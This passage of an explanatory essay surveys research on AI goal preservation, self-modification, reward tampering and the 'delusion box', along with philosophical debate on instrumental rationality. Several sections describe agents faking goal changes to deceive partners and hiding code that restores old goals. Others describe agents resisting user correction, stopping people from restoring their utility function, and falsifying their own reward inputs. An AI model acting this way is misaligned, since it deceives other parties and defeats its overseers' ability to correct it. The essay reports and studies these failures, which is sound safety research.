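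The last step assumes that moral truths hold in every possible world. A similar point applies to a person's goals, though these might be neither true nor false. Whether the cup function assigns higher utility to its own removal can depend on who is threatening the robot, but the threat doesn't change whether cups are worth making.

A goal can also be worth having even if some of the acts it motivates are wrong. Parfit imagines a woman, Clare, whose love for her child is part of the best set of motives she could have. It sometimes leads her to give her child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. Parfit thinks this is wrong when judged impartially, but blameless because it would be wrong for her to lose the motives behind it. Chappell thinks this excuse is too broad, since it would equally excuse someone who acquired malicious desires to save the world and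 then hurt people for fun. He would say that we should be glad this person has the desires but hope he never acts on them.

### Promises, threats and bargains

Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to artificial agents. They ask why an agent that would do better, by U's own measure, with a utility function other than U doesn't just adopt the better behavior and keep U. They answer that in some situations the better behavior includes changing U. For instance, a villain with a brain scanner may demand that the agent adopt a new utility function and be able to check whether it has, so behaving as though it had the new function wouldn't be enough.

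They identify three conditions that probably cover most of the cases in which an agent would want to change its function:

- the agent expects to do better by its old function if it changes;
- it cares about how other agents will treat it;
- other agents can at least partly observe its function.

An agent far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to change its utility function, because it needn't worry about how others treat it. An agent whose utility function nobody can see also has little reason to change it, since the change wouldn't influence anyone.

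Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI wants a woman, Alice, to be nice. It can promise to reward her if she is nice or threaten to punish her if she is mean. Once she has acted, though, giving the reward would no longer be in its interest, and punishing her would only waste resources. Alice anticipates this and ignores both. If the AI visibly gave itself a large penalty for breaking its word, she would take both seriously. Omohundro describes a similar case, in which an agent adds a term to its utility function that values revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and shows the term to an opponent to deter an attack.

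An agent might hope to build a reputation instead. Miller and colleagues agree that this sometimes works, but argue that it works less well when agents can rewrite their goals. An agent caught breaking a promise could later make itself honest and win back everyone's trust, so it has less to lose by cheating now. Others would know this and trust its reputation less. They might also see it as a bad sign that the agent has kept its present utility function when it could have made itself honest.

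An agent may still do better if it remains able to lie. Suppose an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who isn't sure will raid the surrounding fields. An AI that couldn't lie would announce a strong castle, so the attacker could infer from its silence that the castle was weak. If destruction reduces utility by 100 and a raid reduces it by 10, a completely honest AI loses 50 on average. A known liar loses 10 every time, because the attacker learns nothing from it and always raids. The present utility function would favour complete honesty here only if a raid reduced utility by more than 50.

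Whether other changes help or badly hurt an agent depends on its opponent. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would find any share under $80 unbearable could probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. An agent could also deter blackmailers by giving itself a strong aversion to paying them, but it would have to define blackmail carefully, because a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment is also making a demand backed by a refusal.

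One proposal is for an agent to change its utility function to trick its enemies. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies could visibly change its function so that green paperclips would cause it terrible harm. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it. This would serve the original goal, because the original function counts paperclips of any color.

All of these cases depend on somebody responding to the function itself. Bostrom mentions a possible reason for change that does not. An agent might believe that distant agents like itself tend to choose as it does, and so adopt a goal of helping them as evidence that they will do the same for it. But he notes that the agent could achieve an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it had the goal, in which case it can keep its function.

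### Expensive goals and goals about goals

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may intentionally change its final goals. One is social signaling, which covers commitments like the hitchhiker's. Another is when other agents have preferences about the agent's goals, and it has reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. The other two would apply even to an agent alone in the universe.

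A utility function takes up memory, and using it takes time. Suppose the cup robot's function includes a long set of rules for scoring cups made of Martian clay. Deleting the rules would free enough memory to make two more cups, a gain of 2 marks. The robot has a one in a thousand chance of ever finding such clay, and without the rules it would then lose 100 marks. The expected loss is 0.1 marks, which is less than the gain, so the robot should delete the rules.

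Simplifying a function in this way differs from learning which part of it applies. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it finds a proof, its aim changes but its utility function stays the same. It would have a reason to change the function only to save the space taken up by the part that no longer matters.

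An agent can also have goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is the final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. An agent with this goal might see that it isn't compassionate yet and change itself to become so. The ten-mark bonus for keeping the cup function was a goal of this kind that favoured preservation, but a designer could just as easily add a bonus for losing it. If the function gave one mark per cup plus 150 marks for becoming a robot that values plates, keeping it would score 100 and switching would score 150.

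Human cases are harder to classify. People who decide to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. Bostrom suggests that they may want to become the kind of people who care about someone in that way, which would be a goal about their goals. Or they may want the experience and social role of being a parent, and accept the change in their values as part of it. Human goals can also be inconsistent, he adds, and some people might change a few of them to reduce the conflict. In each case, the parents would change their values because of something they already value. He also suggests that when people let their values drift, they may often be revising their beliefs about what they value rather than the values themselves.

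### Giving up part of a goal to save the rest

An agent sometimes accepts a change to its utility function because the alternatives are worse. Self-Aware Systems describes a very poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, a defeated military system that accepts new goals which preserve some of its old ones, and a criminal system that agrees to rehabilitation. Originally, the cup robot would make 100 cups if it kept its function. If its owner will switch it off unless it changes its function, keeping the function means making none, so a compromise that produces 50 looks attractive.

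An agent can also give up part of its goal in a voluntary bargain. Suppose the cup robot shares a workshop with a robot that values only plates. If they fight over the materials, each expects to make 50 of the objects it values. If they cooperate, they can make 120 objects in any mixture. They consider both adopting the same joint utility function, under which they would make 60 cups and 60 plates. Each could inspect the other's code to confirm the change.

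The cup robot evaluates the merger with its present utility function, which counts only cups. Merging scores 60 cups and fighting scores 50, so the robot agrees to merge, even though it will then no longer value only cups. The plate robot does the same calculation with plates and also agrees.

A promise to cooperate might not be enough. Suppose the cup robot could make 90 cups by seizing the materials after the plate robot lowered its guard. The plate robot can foresee this, so it won't lower its guard for a promise. The cup robot might instead pretend to change its function. If the pretense succeeds with probability q and otherwise leads to a fight, its expected utility is 90q + 50(1 − q), which exceeds the 60 from a real change whenever q is above 0.25. Under the present function, a real change is therefore at least as good as a fake only if inspection catches at least three fakes in four.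 Miller and colleagues point out more generally that an agent would prefer to trick others into believing it had changed, so other agents should look for evidence that is difficult to fake.

They also consider a subtler trick, in which an agent really does change but hides a virus that will later restore its old function. The changed agent wouldn't want this, so it would have reason to search its own code for traps its earlier self had left. The resources it spent searching would make the original change less worthwhile.

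The choice of joint function matters as much as the decision to merge. A function that added cups and plates together would score any mixture of 120 objects at 120, including 120 plates and no cups, so the cup robot couldn't rely on getting its 60 cups. A function that counted only the smaller of the two numbers would give its highest score to 60 of each.

Miller and colleagues describe how a merger could go badly wrong. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, after two voluntary changes that each looked like an improvement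 at the time.

The table applies their story to the workshop. Fighting the third robot would leave 40 cups and 40 plates, and giving in would mean making 200 plates and no cups.

| Outcome | Cups | Plates | Marks by the cup function | Marks for cups plus plates | Marks for the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two robots fight | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| They merge | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
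| They merge, then fight the third robot | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| They merge, then give in to it | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Robots that counted cups plus plates would give in, while those that counted whichever number was smaller would fight. A cup robot that foresaw the third robot would have a strong reason to insist on the joint function that counts the smaller number.

Miller and colleagues propose a more general safeguard. When an agent changes its utility function, it can include a massive penalty for any later change that would make things worse by the original function. The former cup robot would then refuse to give in, whichever joint function it had adopted, because 0 cups is worse than 40. Partners may even welcome this penalty, since a plate robot gains little from an ally that could stop valuing plates at its next change.

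The safeguard doesn't guarantee that much of the original goal will survive. Miller and colleagues predict that in a very competitive environment, where falling slightly behind means destruction, agents will under plausible conditions abandon almost all of their original functions in favor of ones that help them survive. They take this as evidence against a strong version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and the strong version says that this holds in every environment. A paperclip maximizer under such competition might repeatedly reduce the weight it puts on paperclips. Each reduction could score higher under its original function, since a successor that gives paperclips a little weight will make more of them than one that has been destroyed.

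## What do formal models of self-modifying agents prove?

Unlike Gandhi, who has to refuse the pill only once, an agent that can rewrite itself faces a similar choice at every step, and each choice is made by the agent that the previous one produced. A change that looks harmless could therefore produce a successor that makes a worse one. Everitt and colleagues designed a model to find out when an agent keeps following its original utility function through a long series of these choices. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

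### A move and a utility function at every step

In the model, the agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment responds with a percept e_t, which is whatever the agent perceives next. Each action combines a move in the world, m_t, with the agent's next utility function, u_{t+1}:

a_t = (m_t, u_{t+1})

In the policy version of the model, the second part is the name of the next policy, π_{t+1}.

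A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent adds up the scores but gives less weight to later ones, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

total utility = u(step 1) + γ · u(step 2) + γ² · u(step 3) + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and every step scores 1, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the highest possible score. In general, the maximum is 1/(1 − γ).

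The two versions of the model allow nearly the same changes. Changing the utility function also changes the policy, because the successor will act according to the new function. Conversely, for any policy there is a utility function that assigns maximum utility when the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen, and zero otherwise. An agent that adopts this function will follow the policy, so an agent that can choose any utility function can give itself any behaviour.

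The model lets the agent make any modification at any step without penalty, which is more freedom than real machines have. Everitt and colleagues accept this exaggeration because an agent that doesn't harm itself when it has unlimited power to rewrite itself should also not harm itself when that power is limited.

They also assume *modification independence*, meaning that neither percepts nor utilities depend on the record of past modifications. The environment therefore can't react to the agent's utility function.

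### Whose scores, and whose moves?

The agent has to predict and score a long future to compare keeping its utility function with changing it. Its designers must decide which utility function the agent uses to score that future and which policy it expects to follow later. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these two respects.

The *hedonistic* agent scores each step with the function it will have just after acting at that step. The *ignorant* agent scores everything with its present function, but predicts the future as if its present policy π would choose every later move, whatever it changes now. The *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but expects each later move to come from the policy it will have by then. Let h_t be the history up to and including step t. The values of an action at step t are then

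hedonistic: E_π[ u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ · u_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ² · u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + … ]

ignorant: E_π[ u_t(h_t) + γ · u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² · u_t(h_{t+2}) + … ]

realistic: E_real[ u_t(h_t) + γ · u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² · u_t(h_{t+2}) + … ]

E_π is the average over futures in which π makes every later choice, and E_real is the average over futures in which each successor makes its own choices. The subscripts on u change only along the hedonistic line.

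Suppose the chess program can replace its function with one that always returns 1, γ is 0.9, and the program's play earns an average of 0.5 per step by its present function. After the switch, its successor would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and its play would earn only 0.1 per step by the old function. In the formal model, the program makes its usual move at the same time as it switches, so its play gets worse only from the next step.

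Keeping the function is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to all three agents, but they disagree about switching. The hedonistic agent expects 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects its present policy to go on playing as before, so it gets 5 again. The realistic agent expects 0.5 for the present move and 0.1 for every move after it:

0.5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.4

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy expected to act in it | Keep | Switch |
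|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have at each step | the present one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | the present one | the one it will have by then | 5 | 1.4 |

An agent that predicts its future policy can still abandon its original goal if it scores outcomes with its future utility function. It would foresee that its chess was going to get worse, but it would still expect a score of 10 from switching, because the new function gives bad chess full marks too.

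### What the three theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For a hedonistic agent, a policy that always selects the full-marks function is optimal (Theorem 14). No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that maximum whatever moves it makes in the world. Other policies may also be optimal. A hedonistic program that could already earn 1 at every step by playing chess would gain nothing by switching to the full-marks function.

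Once it has switched utility functions, such an agent might not care whether anyone turns it off. Or it might care only about surviving to keep getting the highest score, which would give it a reason to stop people from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues leave open which would happen, and regard the second as the most dangerous failure in their model.

Under Theorem 15, the ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in one self-modification, because the difference affects neither its scores nor its predictions. The agent has no incentive to damage itself, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so. A robot of this kind might take a shortcut through a furnace because it expects to keep working normally afterward.

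An agent can be ignorant in this sense even if it has accurate information about its own hardware, because the calculation that picks its actions may not use that information. For example, a program could contain a perfect model of the furnace's effect on its circuits and still choose its actions with a formula that assumes its current policy will continue.

Theorem 16 is the main result. Suppose that an agent's first policy, π_1, is optimal by the realistic calculation with the original function u_1. Let Q_1(h, a) be the realistic value of taking action a after history h, as scored by u_1. Then at every step t, and for every history h that the agent's own choices can lead to,

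Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h))

Any policy the agent later adopts performs as well as its original policy would have in the same situation, as measured by the original utility function.

The proof goes one step at a time. The first action is optimal by assumption, and it includes the choice of a successor. Suppose the successor would do worse than the original by 2 after a reply that the opponent makes one time in a hundred, and equally well otherwise. Choosing this successor lowers expected utility by 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018. Keeping the present policy avoids that loss, so an action that included this successor wouldn't have been optimal. The model gives every percept some positive probability, so even a flaw that shows up only after a very unlikely percept lowers expected utility. The successor must therefore act optimally by u_1 too, and the same reasoning applies to the successor it chooses.

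The agent may still modify itself, for example by adopting a faster program that makes equally good moves. It can also adopt a successor that plays badly in some positions, as long as the game can't reach them. A program that has opened with its king's pawn loses nothing if its successor would play badly in games that began with the queen's pawn.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well as measured by u_1, because they maximise u_1. The theorem extends this to their successors. If u_1 rewards the wrong thing, every successor will pursue it just as faithfully, and the agent will resist correction.

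The same faithfulness can undo features that designers included on purpose. Suppose they make the chess program play a random move 5% of the time to keep discovering new lines of play. Random moves usually lower expected utility, so a realistic program may rewrite itself to stop making them. If the designers also built the program to update its utility function as it learns what they want, it may switch off that learning too.

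### Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

The model of a realistic agent assumes that the agent compares expected utilities perfectly, but doesn't explain how it computes them. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that has to make the comparison itself. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the available knowledge of the environment, and its utility function, which is typically the sum of expected rewards over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it right away has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. If it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace all of the old code, including the proof searcher.

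Such a machine doesn't simply make the first small improvement it finds, because leaving its code as it is includes the option of searching for a larger one. Suppose a rewrite would bring the machine's future utility to 6, but further searching can be expected to find one that brings it to 7, even after subtracting the utility lost by waiting. The machine can't prove that switching now is better than waiting, so it waits. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal, given the machine's resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

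The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful. Like the realistic agent, it judges the change by its current function. Because the proof concerns expected utility, the machine may accept a gamble if it can prove that the gamble is favourable.

The machine therefore ignores every improvement whose value it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because a proof would take too long. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by the limits of logic, because if no proof of an improvement exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt improvements after testing them, and it may be very hard to turn their test results into a proof about the rest of a machine's lifetime.

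Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that doesn't search for proofs. The agent picks the action and next policy with the highest expected utility. Proposition 4 shows that it never changes its policy if the discount factor stays constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to be better after some percept, but the agent's own policy already makes the best available choice after every percept.

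The condition that a change must be a strict improvement, which Schmidhuber's machine also has, settles every tie in favour of staying the same. The ignorant chess program has a tie, 5 against 5, so under this condition it too will keep its function. As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's result therefore holds for ignorant agents as well. It establishes that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 covers *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties, and Theorem 15 shows that ignorant agents have no such guarantee. A result about every optimal policy is more useful for safety, because a designer wants to know that nothing can go wrong.

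Hibbard explains why an agent can still improve its beliefs under Proposition 4. An agent can't use its present predictions to work out that different predictions would be more accurate, because it would be checking the new ones against the old. It has to find the model that best explains what has already happened. Past events can't test a utility function in this way, so in his framework the agent uses its current function to judge a change by its predicted consequences.

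### When other people can see or correct the goal

Theorem 16 assumes modification independence, which rules out anyone like the driver in the desert, who reads the hitchhiker's disposition before deciding whether to stop. The theorem is therefore consistent with the hitchhiker doing better by his own standard if he changes.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, split this assumption into three parts:

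- the agent's function has no direct effect on the world;
- the function gives the agent no information about what will happen in the world;
- the function scores states of the world, and not which function the agent has.

The hitchhiker violates the first condition. The second would fail if an agent could learn something useful by changing its function and watching how its user reacted. A robot that gets ten extra marks for keeping its function violates the third. If all three conditions hold, a realistic agent's only reason to influence its future function is to preserve it.

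Results like this come from diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent that maximises reward can have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a path exists, the diagram alone doesn't show whether the agent has a reason.

The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. Two tiles flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between plus one and minus one, and the agent can step on them at any time.

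An ordinary reward-maximising agent uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and then collects both. A realistic agent avoids the tiles and the user, and gathers rocks. An agent that, like the ignorant agent, plans as if its present function would choose all its later moves doesn't step on the tiles or go out of its way to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

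So the defect that lets a robot walk into a furnace also lets a user correct it. The agent won't give up anything to protect its utility function or to prevent a correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent with the correctable design can waste effort because it doesn't plan for the correction. It may push several rocks into the goal area before the user changes its function, and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

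### The delusion box

A realistic chess program would keep its utility function, but it could still cheat by altering the software that sends its rewards. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any incoming observation with another.

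"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" considers four kinds of agent, each with access to a box that can alter what the agent observes. One maximises reward, one tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, one tries to predict its next observation correctly, and one tries to gain knowledge. The paper argues that the first three will use the box. The reward-maximising agent programs it to show a reward of 1 forever. The goal-seeking agent programs it to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The predictor programs it to show something perfectly predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent won't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from observations that it wrote itself.

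The argument about reward also gives a threshold. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, if there is one. Trying the box is worth more than P, and not trying it is worth less than P · r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

P > 1/(2 − r)

A chess program that earns 0.5 per step would hold out until it was two-thirds sure, and one that earned 0.9 would hold out until it was about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau present these claims as arguments, not full proofs.

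The Gödel machine does not prevent this, as they note. If its utility function adds up rewards that arrive as inputs, using the box really does raise its utility, and a proof of this would justify cheating.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It protects its original goal but no longer does the job the goal was meant to describe.

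Hibbard proposes that an agent's utility function should score its model of the world instead of its observations. For example, he can't see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how happy they are in his model of the world. Watching a film about happy dogs would change what he sees without making his own dogs any happier in that model. An agent built this way first learns a model of its environment, and its utility function then scores something in that model, such as a particular person's health.

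Hibbard tests the idea on two toy environments. In one, the agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the current position of a switch it can observe. An agent that watches the switch can predict it with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 on average. If it uses a delusion box, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent needs accurate observations to act well, so it leaves the box alone.

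The solution works only if the agent needs to keep observing its environment. In a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself. Designers must also write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so their description of the target may match nothing in that model, or the wrong thing. Hibbard expects designers to solve this problem for machines in the physical world, but two examples don't show that the method works in general.

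In their later paper, Everitt and colleagues count both falsified inputs and changes to the reward function as reward tampering. In one example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite navigation, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They analyse Hibbard's proposal as a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input, and find that it creates a new way for the goal to change. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stays the same, it will now encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world hasn't changed. An agent that wants to preserve its goal must therefore also preserve its predictive model, or update the reward function to match the new one.

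### Small mistakes that grow

All these results assume an agent that plans without mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the model of Theorem 16 but lets the agent make small mistakes. An *ε-optimizer* chooses an option whose expected utility is at most ε below that of the best option. An agent that cannot self-modify remains an ε-optimizer if it starts as one, but an agent that can self-modify can choose a successor that isn't one.

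Discounting is what makes room for this. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start. The first agent can overlook it if this comes to no more than ε, so the loss at step t, measured from that step onward, can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

until it reaches the maximum possible utility, 1/(1 − γ). Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The agent starts within 0.01 of the best possible total, out of a maximum of 10. By step 23 the permitted loss is about 0.1, by step 45 it is about 1, and from step 67 it is the whole 10. The first agent could hand over to a series of successors that play well for a while and then throw everything away, and by its own calculation this would cost next to nothing.

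These limits apply to the average over all possible outcomes, so a successor could also waste the entire future much sooner if it did so only after a rare percept. With the same numbers, a percept with probability 0.001 can trigger the loss of all 10 marks, because 0.001 × 10 is only 0.01.

Setting ε to 0 makes the permitted loss 0 at every step, which recovers Theorem 16. Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case is nearly attainable, but they don't claim that a typical agent would come close to it. How much the loss matters to the agent's owners also depends on why it discounts. They lose only 0.01 by their own standard if they care less about later steps, but if they care equally about every step and added the discount to make planning easier, the agent can fail them completely.

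Other imperfections are much less dangerous. Suppose the agent plans perfectly, but its utility function gives each step a score that is off by as much as 0.01. Its loss by the correct function is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit doesn't grow with time. The loss is also limited for an agent that has slightly inaccurate beliefs or discounts the future too steeply. Each of these agents judges every modification by the same slightly wrong standard, and won't accept a successor that does worse by it. A planning error is more dangerous because it can affect the choice of the next planner.

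Tětek and colleagues doubt that an agent in their model would necessarily protect itself by remembering that it makes mistakes and leaving its code alone, because it would be just as liable to error when deciding how cautious to be. They suggest studying agents that can reason about their own limits more precisely than about the rest of the world. Their model leaves out human operators who could notice the decline and correct it.

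### Learning what an upgrade is worth

An agent with limited computing power also has difficulty working out what more computing power is worth. Suppose the chess program could buy a faster processor. To estimate the processor's value by looking ahead, it would have to know which moves it would find with the faster processor, and it can't calculate these in time on the slow one. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, suggests that it could learn the value from experience instead.

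His *self-modelling* agent goes back over its history and calculates how well things went after each past action. If u_i is the score at step i and the present step is t, the recorded value of the action at step i is

(u_i + γ · u_{i+1} + … + γ^(t−i) · u_t) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The denominator scales up a short record so that the agent can compare it with a long one. If the program scored 0.5 on each of three steps and γ is 0.9, the sum is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355. Dividing by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives 5, which is also the value of scoring 0.5 forever.

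The agent treats these values as further observations and learns a model that predicts them with the rest. It then picks the action with the highest predicted value. Hibbard mentions a study of chess programs that found a rough relation between how far ahead a program searches and how well it plays. An agent that had learned such a relation could estimate the value of a faster processor without working out any of the moves it would then make.

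This agent needs no assumption about what form its successors will take, but it has no counterpart to Theorem 16. Its choices are only as good as its predictions, and it may have to predict the effects of a change unlike any it has tried. If the agent could replace the function that calculates its records with one that always returned 1, an accurate model would predict excellent records from then on, and the agent would seem to have the same reason to switch as the hedonistic agent.

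*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a related problem for an agent whose utility comes from the values that people assign to events. If the agent always uses people's latest values, it can keep up as they change their minds, but it can also raise its score by making people easier to please. If its definition instead tells it to make each decision using people's values at a set date, and to move that date forward as time passes, it gains nothing by altering people. But it may delete the instruction to move the date, because at any given moment it is maximising utility according to the values from one date, and the instruction would replace them with those from a later one.

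Hibbard proposes using people's latest values but giving no credit to any action that raises the score by changing those values. The agent compares how people before and after the action would rate the same events, and counts an increase against the action. It does this for past actions and has to generalise from them to new ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would always generalise correctly, and suggests that designers may have to settle for estimating the probability that it will.

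## Is it irrational to give up a goal, and which goals should judge the change?

The theorem about realistic agents applies to machines built to score the whole future by their current utility function. It doesn't tell us whether an agent that worked differently would be making a mistake. The usual argument for goal preservation suggests that it would, because an agent that gives up its goal loses something it needs to achieve that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025), arguing that an agent can abandon a goal without any failure of instrumental rationality.

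### A failure that comes too late

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler call this *means-rationality* and distinguish it from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends based on reasons. A smoker who buys cigarettes because she wants to smoke is means-rational. If she stops wanting to smoke because she concludes that smoking isn't worth wanting, she is ends-rational.

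Ends-rationality could lead an agent to drop a goal. But people who expect almost any superintelligence to keep its goals usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, under which it could have almost any goal. They therefore can't assume that it chooses its ends for good reasons, and have to rely on means-rationality alone.

One example in the paper is about Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents her with it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. There was no cake to eat on Monday while she still had the goal, so she fell short only of a goal she used to have. The timing problem is that there seems to be no moment at which she fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

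Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and deny only that means-rationality requires the agent to keep it. They don't predict that intelligent machines will drop their goals, since an agent that is free to drop a goal may never do so. Ronya differs from a hedonistic agent, which has an incentive to switch to a goal that is easier to satisfy. She needn't gain any satisfaction from giving up cake, but she doesn't lose anything that she still wants when the cake arrives.

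Gandhi could have reasons to refuse the murder pill that have nothing to do with means and ends, so his refusal doesn't necessarily refute this. If murder really is wrong, that may be a reason not to turn himself into a murderer. Losing a goal can also make a person's life worse, as when someone stops caring about her friends. A machine might have neither moral reasons nor well-being, yet the argument for goal preservation is supposed to apply to it too.

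### Marian and the button

Another of their examples, simplified here, makes the case harder. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall half painted. She knows this but doesn't press the button.

On the first day, Marian wants a blue wall and spends the day painting. On the second day, she no longer wants a blue wall and stops painting. According to the timing argument, she therefore does nothing irrational on either day.

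Southan, Ward and Semler consider what they call the delay objection. If Marian poured the rest of her paint down the drain on the first evening, she would be irrational that evening, even though she wouldn't need the paint until the next morning. Leaving the button alone also ensures that she won't finish, so it should be irrational too.

They reply that a goal is a special kind of means. If Marian pours away the paint, she will wake up wanting a blue wall and be unable to produce one. If she doesn't press the button, she will wake up without the goal, so she will never be failing to achieve a goal she has. In their view, means-rationality forbids arranging the first outcome but not the second.

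Critics answer that Marian is already means-irrational when she decides not to press the button, whatever she wants the next day. Someone is means-irrational when she fails to take a means that she knows is necessary to her goal, whether or not she achieves the goal. A careful climber who is stopped by an avalanche, for example, isn't means-irrational. When Marian makes her decision, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing the button.

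Philosophers' usual account of instrumental incoherence seems to favour the critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable agreement that a person violates some requirement if three things are true of her at a time t:

- she intends at t to achieve an end;
- she believes at t that she will achieve it only if she intends at t to take a certain means;
- she does not intend at t to take that means.

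The word "only" and the repeated "at t" both matter. A new doctoral student doesn't need to intend today to submit the final paperwork for her degree, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Marian can't trust her later self to do the same. At the last moment when she can still press the button, all three conditions hold, and none of them refers to what she will want tomorrow.

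Philosophers often count anything that may help to bring about an end as a means to it, including a step that removes an obstacle. Vaccination, for example, is a means to finishing the school year if it prevents an illness that would keep a pupil at home. Pressing the button looks like the same kind of means, because it prevents a change of heart that would keep Marian from finishing the wall. This makes it harder to insist that keeping a goal isn't a means to achieving it.

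Even if Marian is incoherent, it doesn't follow that she ought to press the button. A madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war is coherent if he intends to press the button that starts it, but on some theories of reasons he has no reason to do so. If he let his desire lapse as Marian does, he would violate the same requirement, even though the lapse would be better for everyone else.

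### Dropping a goal and letting it lapse

Marian still has her goal when she passes the button. Her behavior would be easier to defend if she gave up the goal on the spot and therefore didn't bother with the button.

Many philosophers think that instrumental rationality only forbids a combination of attitudes, a view they call *wide-scope*. Suppose someone intends to catch the seven o'clock train and believes that she must set an alarm to do so, but doesn't intend to set one. These attitudes are incoherent together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to resolve this. She can decide to set the alarm, give up catching the train, or stop believing that she needs the alarm. One objection is that these don't seem equally rational, since abandoning the belief just to escape the conflict looks worse than the other two. But if giving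 up the train is acceptable, giving up the wall should be as well.

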